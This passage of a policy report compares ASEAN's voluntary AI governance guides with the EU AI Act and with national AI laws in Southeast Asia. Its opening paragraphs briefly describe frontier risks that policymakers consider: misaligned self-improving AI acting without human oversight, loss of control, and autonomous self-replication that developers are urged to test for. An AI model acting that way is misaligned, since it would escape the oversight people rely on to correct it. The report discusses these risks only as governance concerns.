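ASEAN discusses the more distant dangers on a single page, under the heading "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". It mentions that advanced systems could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also describes a possible loss of control, which it says experts disagree about, and misalignment, in which self-improving AI systems work without human oversight and pursue goals that harm people. The systemic risks include effects on jobs and energy use.

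ASEAN's January 2025 guide on generative AI described a broad consensus that existing technology could not escape human control. It also stated that generative AI systems "are not creative, self-aware, or intelligent", which is oddly confident for a document that later considers self-improving machines.

The 2025 guide's only measure that deals directly with alignment is sharing research on it, including between national AI safety institutes. IMDA had been more specific, writing that human ability to control AI must keep pace with "future catastrophic risks" and that developers should test for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, in which a system makes working copies of itself. ASEAN did not take up that advice, although its framework has a chapter with the same title as IMDA's.

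### Sources and consultation

The 2025 guide discloses more about its sources than the 2024 guide did. Its methodology appendix lists 32 documents selected from a longer literature review. Five are from Singapore, including the Generative AI Framework, the 2020 Model Framework and the 2023 discussion paper. No other ASEAN member state has a document on the list. The list also includes documents from the United States, China, the EU, the OECD, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

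According to the appendix, the member states consulted each other extensively, and experts from Accenture also gave their views. Accenture also supplied a use case and the introduction's estimate of generative AI's economic value, which is nearly "S$6 trillion" for the whole Asia-Pacific region through 2038. The estimate is in Singapore dollars, a strange choice for a regional document and probably another sign that the guide was drafted in Singapore.

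The appendix does not mention consultations with other companies or with civil society. But many companies had already commented on Singapore's Generative AI Framework. IMDA thanked Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for their feedback, along with the US Department of Commerce and the US-ASEAN Business Council. Any changes they obtained could have reached the ASEAN guide through Singapore.

### The Working Group

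The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore's IMDA chairs, wrote the Expanded Guide. ASEAN's senior digital officials set up the group in Phnom Penh in March 2024, as the 2024 Guide had recommended. Singapore also chaired the Digital Ministers' Meeting until it handed over to Thailand in January 2025, according to MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025). For most of the guide's preparation, Singapore therefore led both the body that drafted it and the one that would endorse it.

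In January 2025 the ministers gave the Working Group a wider mandate to lead and coordinate ASEAN's AI initiatives. IMDA lists the group's tasks as writing regional frameworks and standards, developing industry-specific assessments, sharing research and training officials. The group's partners include the United States, China, the EU and UNESCO, as well as Microsoft and Google. Its June 2025 meeting in Singapore coincided with a Microsoft seminar, and its September meeting there coincided with a course for policy leaders organised with Google and a local university. The two companies thus have regular access to the region's AI officials, though this does not show that they changed any text.

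The ministers met again in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. In ASEAN's (2026) joint statement, they welcomed new guidelines on scams, submarine cables and digital platforms, but no new guide on AI. They noted the Working Group's progress and a project that had collected industry recommendations designed as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration*, they agreed to harmonise AI policy and strengthen safety efforts "under the lead of" the Working Group. This confirmed Singapore's central position, even though the group had produced no major new text.

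Malaysia has meanwhile promoted a second body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish the network, and its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*. The network could become a rival source of ideas, but for now its role is to support the Working Group, and it will draw on the two ASEAN guides among other texts, as Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports. In July 2026 the network still did not formally exist, but ASEAN's secretary-general promised in *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026) that it would be established by the end of the year.

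### Singapore's framework for AI agents

On 22 January 2026, six days after the Hanoi meeting, Teo launched a third Singaporean framework at Davos. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking a trip or changing a company's records. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the world. Like the earlier frameworks, it is not binding. It recommends technical and organisational safeguards and stresses that people remain accountable, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

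IMDA added more than ten case studies to the framework in May 2026. It also added advice on systems with several agents, agents from other companies and automation bias, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026). IMDA had expanded the first Model Framework in much the same way.

There is no sign yet that ASEAN has adopted a version of it. The ministers did not mention it in Hanoi, but they met before its launch. ASEAN took four years to turn the 2020 Model Framework into a regional guide but less than eight months to do the same for generative AI, so a ten-month delay is not unusual. The next obvious occasion to adopt one is the ministers' meeting in Brunei in January 2027.

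### Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair

Singapore will chair ASEAN as a whole in 2027. Teo set out its digital plans at a conference in Jakarta in June 2026, as Baharudin (2026) reported in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. The priority is to help small businesses, workers and governments use AI. Singapore will invest in shared language models and governance toolkits, make it easier for data to cross borders and try to align the region's approaches to AI governance.

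Teo said that Singapore preferred to set out principles while the science was still developing, and that ASEAN had adopted "broadly the same approach" (Teo, in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*). She cited the 2024 Guide and an ASEAN programme on AI governance and safety testing as examples. But she insisted that the plans for 2027 were ASEAN's agenda and not just Singapore's. Other members seem comfortable with Singapore's leadership. Vietnam, for instance, offered to support Singapore in leading ASEAN's work on AI, according to Viet Nam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Viet Nam, Singapore eye stronger cooperation in 5G, AI governance*.

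Singapore will also chair ASEAN as a new trade agreement takes effect. The members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026 and want it to start in early 2027. Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it contains common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, though countries will move at different speeds. Unlike the two guides, it is legally binding, according to Ariffin (2026) in *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement*.

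The agreement's AI provisions may be fairly modest. In March 2026, while negotiations were still under way, *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* (Superamanian, 2026) listed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics". Superamanian, who heads the ASEAN Secretariat's digital economy division, described the aim as helping regulators work together on standards and rules. If the final text kept to that aim, the agreement requires governments to cooperate on AI but imposes no duties on the companies that build or use it.

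## The ASEAN guides compared with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, six months after ASEAN launched the 2024 Guide, and it applies in all 27 EU countries. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators have chosen.

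The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It leaves most other systems alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and similar tools.

| | EU AI Act | ASEAN guides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary; national laws take precedence |
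| Who is addressed | Developers and deployers, including some outside the EU | 2024: developers, deployers and governments. 2025: regional policymakers |
| Who decides how risky a system is | Lawmakers, through a list of high-risk uses | The company |
| Banned uses | Several, such as social scoring and sexual deepfakes made without consent | None |
| General-purpose models | Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data; those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks | No duties; ideas for ASEAN to explore |
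| Enforcement | National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office | None |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | None |
| Remedies for individuals | Complaint to an authority; explanation of some decisions | A review, if the company offers one |

The most important difference in practice is who decides how risky a system is. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A developer can argue that its system falls into one of these areas but poses little risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the developer must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Under the 2024 Guide, a company places its own system on the probability-severity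 matrix and doesn't have to show the result to anyone.

The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) suggests that the European model may have partly influenced ASEAN's risk-based approach. That could be true of the three risk levels (minimal, medium and high), which ASEAN added. But the matrix came from Singapore's PDPC, which published it more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

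### Which parts of the Act apply in December 2026

The EU is introducing the Act in stages, and in 2026 it postponed the biggest one. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The timetable is now as follows:

- **Since February 2025:** the original bans, and a duty to train staff who work with AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, so companies must support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.
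- **Since August 2025:** the duties for developers of general-purpose models, although *Article 113* of the original Act delayed the fines for these developers by a further year.
- **Since August 2026:** most of the transparency rules.
- **Since 2 December 2026:** new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Generative systems that were on the market before August must now also mark their output as artificial.
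- **From 2 December 2027:** the duties for the listed high-risk uses, 16 months later than planned.
- **From 2 August 2028:** the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

The high-risk duties also won't apply to many existing systems. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, according to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

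In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that compliance was a heavier burden than they had expected because the technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the necessary oversight. The law firm White & Case warns companies in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the extra time to comply does not materially reduce the work.

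The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in other ways. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect a company's premises and demand access to its systems. If the company refuses, they can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

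### An example: screening job applications

Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applications and reject the weakest. The European Commission's *Employment* page warns that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. The Act therefore lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the Commission's draft guidelines specifically mention CV screening, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports.

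The company is unlikely to qualify for an exception. The European Commission says, for example, that a tool that matches jobseekers with vacancies cannot use the exceptions because it directly affects which candidates employers see. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a system is probably high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career prospects, livelihood or rights.

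From December 2027, the developer of a new screening system will have to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. For recruitment software, the developer carries out the final conformity check itself, so the EU relies on self-assessment here too. But the developer must keep the evidence, and an authority can ask to see it.

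The company that uses the system has its own duties under Article 26 of the Act:

1. follow the developer's instructions;
2. assign competent people to oversee the system, with the authority to overrule it;
3. make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
4. monitor the system and report serious incidents;
5. keep the system's logs for at least six months;
6. tell applicants that it is using AI.

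A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the AI played in the decision. If the company ignores its duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

In December 2026, however, hardly any of this applies. The company must support its employees' AI literacy, and it may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work, a ban that probably covers software marketed as reading candidates' emotions in video interviews. Older laws on data protection and discrimination also apply. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, notes more generally that a delay postpones only the duties specific to AI.

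The 2024 Guide names résumé screening as a common use of AI and mentions that algorithms have discriminated against women applying for jobs. But it doesn't give this use a risk level. A careful company would probably rate the severity of harm as high, since a wrongful rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood, and would have a person make each decision.

ASEAN recommends much of what the EU will require of the company. It advises the company to use representative training data, test the results for bias, tell applicants about the AI and let them request a review of a decision. If the company buys the software, it can require the developer by contract to provide information. ASEAN advises against using gender or ethnicity to make decisions but encourages companies to use this data to check for unfair results. The EU allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for these checks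 only when strictly necessary, and requires them to delete the data afterwards.

The advice is similar, but a company in Southeast Asia could decide that the harm is minor, let the software reject people automatically and tell nobody. It would face no consequences from ASEAN as long as it obeyed national law. However, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Act may apply directly to foreign companies that use AI to assess candidates based in the EU, so a Singaporean bank hiring in Frankfurt could have to follow the European rules.

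### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of ASEAN's approach mostly point to the differences between its members. Fong considers the light touch "more strategically apt" for such a diverse region. In June 2024 she found that only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had taken concrete steps towards specific AI governance policies. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs made a similar argument in the National Law Review, calling guidance a healthy balance for a region where many markets are still in the early stages of digital development.

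The EU's delay strengthens this argument. If wealthy countries with experienced regulators could not prepare their standards and authorities in two years, Laos and Myanmar would struggle to do it at all. The argument is weaker for outright bans, because a government can prohibit an app that undresses people in photographs without technical standards, although it still needs police or regulators who can enforce the ban.

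Another argument, in line with Teo's preference for principles, is that guidance is easier to revise than law. ASEAN added its second guide within a year. But laws can change quickly too, and the EU passed the Omnibus, including the new bans, in about eight months. ASEAN calls the 2024 Guide a living document, but a promise to review it does not guarantee frequent updates.

The effect on investment is disputed. The Singaporean and Philippine officials who spoke to Reuters in 2023 feared that hasty rules would stifle innovation. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, argues that common binding rules could instead attract investors by making the region a more trustworthy place to develop AI. Neither side has offered much evidence that AI rules have changed where companies invest.

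### The case against

Trajano, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, accepts that the voluntary approach has helped the region's digital economy. But she thinks it is no longer enough to deal with risks such as deepfakes during elections. In her view, ASEAN should find out which members are ready for enforceable rules and let them start. She would like Singapore to lead, since it has already shown with its Cybersecurity Act that it can regulate technology effectively.

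The companies most likely to cause harm can ignore a voluntary guide. Fong favours a light touch but warns that the guide's flexibility could make it ineffective. She wants governments to pay more attention to what happens after harm has occurred, including legal recourse when AI infringes intellectual property. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) points out that adoption and enforcement of ASEAN's guidelines depend on each member state's discretion and capacity.

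The ASEAN guides are also weak on protecting rights. EU lawmakers name fundamental rights among the things the AI Act protects, whereas ASEAN left human rights out of its seven principles. Under the 2024 Guide, companies should avoid discrimination and consider vulnerable people, but a person who suffers discrimination cannot rely on the Guide in court. National laws may help, depending on the country.

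Technology companies saw a draft of the 2024 Guide, but IMDA does not mention civil society in its account of the consultations. This doesn't prove that the companies weakened the text. Binding rules would not prevent company influence, since companies also lobby lawmakers.

Kashyap suggests an approach between those of the ASEAN guides and the EU AI Act. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses the country's banks, published good practices for managing AI. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it can check during inspections whether the bank follows them and examine it more closely if it doesn't, so banks have good reason to take this voluntary guidance seriously. No regulator plays this role for the ASEAN guides, but national regulators of banks or hospitals could use them in the same way.

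### Who uses the guides

Governments have made some use of the 2024 Guide. Brunei has published a national guide with the same title and a similar approach, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar follow the ASEAN text closely in regional work, according to Trajano. The Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 also draws on the 2024 Guide's recommendations to governments (ASEAN, 2025).

Uptake among companies is harder to measure because they don't have to report whether they follow the guide. Its case studies describe practices companies already had, so they are not evidence that the guide changed anyone's behaviour.

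The region's banks may provide a better test. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that the banks' associations agreed in Manila in November 2026 to develop a common baseline for AI governance. This shows that companies want common standards, but not necessarily ASEAN's. The banks could base their standards on the 2024 Guide, or on guidance that financial regulators in Singapore and Indonesia have already issued.

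### Vietnam's AI law

On 1 March 2026, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law. Less than two years earlier, Fong had placed it among the ASEAN members that had only mentioned AI governance in their plans.

Like the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law sorts systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. According to Kashyap, these requirements are documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. The law also applies to foreign developers of high-risk systems, who must keep a contact point in Vietnam. If a system needs certification before use, the developer must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A regulator may still struggle to pursue a company abroad, but it can question the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the system.

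Vietnam gives systems that were already in use 12 months to comply, until March 2027, or 18 months, until September 2027, if they are in healthcare, education or finance. Unless Vietnam changes this timetable, it will therefore apply its rules to existing high-risk systems before the EU applies its own to new ones.

On 27 February 2026, two days before the law was due to take effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium to give companies time to prepare. The law came into force on schedule.

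Kashyap thinks extra time can be reasonable if companies use it well. During any delay, he would require banks, hospitals and ministries to get test results from their suppliers and to run their own tests of the systems on local data. For example, a model that works well in English may misread medical notes in Thai.

### Other member states

Four other large members are also moving beyond general guidance, though not all of them are planning an AI law:

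- **Malaysia** plans to put an AI Governance Bill before parliament in early 2027. The digital minister described it in October 2026 as a framework for all sectors that would complement existing laws.
- **Indonesia** had two presidential regulations awaiting signature in September 2026, one on an AI roadmap and the other on AI ethics.
- **Thailand** was reviewing a draft decree in September 2025 that drew on the EU's risk-based approach. Trajano reports that it would ban some uses, require the registration of high-risk systems and penalise companies that failed to comply. A second draft law was meant to promote innovation and lower regulatory barriers.
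- **The Philippines** adopted a national AI governance framework by executive order in November 2026. The order also creates a council of government agencies to coordinate the work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026).

The Philippines had once planned to go further by proposing a regional legal framework for AI. In January 2024, about two weeks before the launch of the 2024 Guide, House Speaker Martin Romualdez said at Davos that the country would do so when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. He wanted to base the framework on draft Philippine legislation.

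There is no sign that ASEAN has adopted such a framework, and it is unclear whether the Philippines ever formally proposed one. The Philippines' year as chair instead produced the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in October 2026 that it would guide the region on AI (CNA, 2026, *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy*). When the ministers signed it in November, the Philippine finance secretary, Frederick Go, called for responsible AI adoption to support jobs and business growth (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). If the agreement only requires governments to cooperate on AI, it falls well short of what Romualdez had in mind.

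### Whether national laws contradict the guide

Vietnam's law does not legally conflict with the 2024 Guide, because existing and future national laws take precedence over the Guide. The two also overlap a lot in practice, so a company that has followed ASEAN's advice on documentation, testing and human oversight will already have done some of the work that Vietnam requires.

A company might use ASEAN's matrix to rate its system as low-risk, but if Vietnamese law treats the system as high-risk, the company must follow the law. The guide also encourages governments to make their AI frameworks compatible, which becomes harder as each country writes its own definitions and procedures. Fong warned in 2024 that the members' different starting points and approaches could make compatibility difficult. If Malaysia and Thailand pass their own laws, a company selling the same hospital software there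 and in Vietnam may have to classify it three times.
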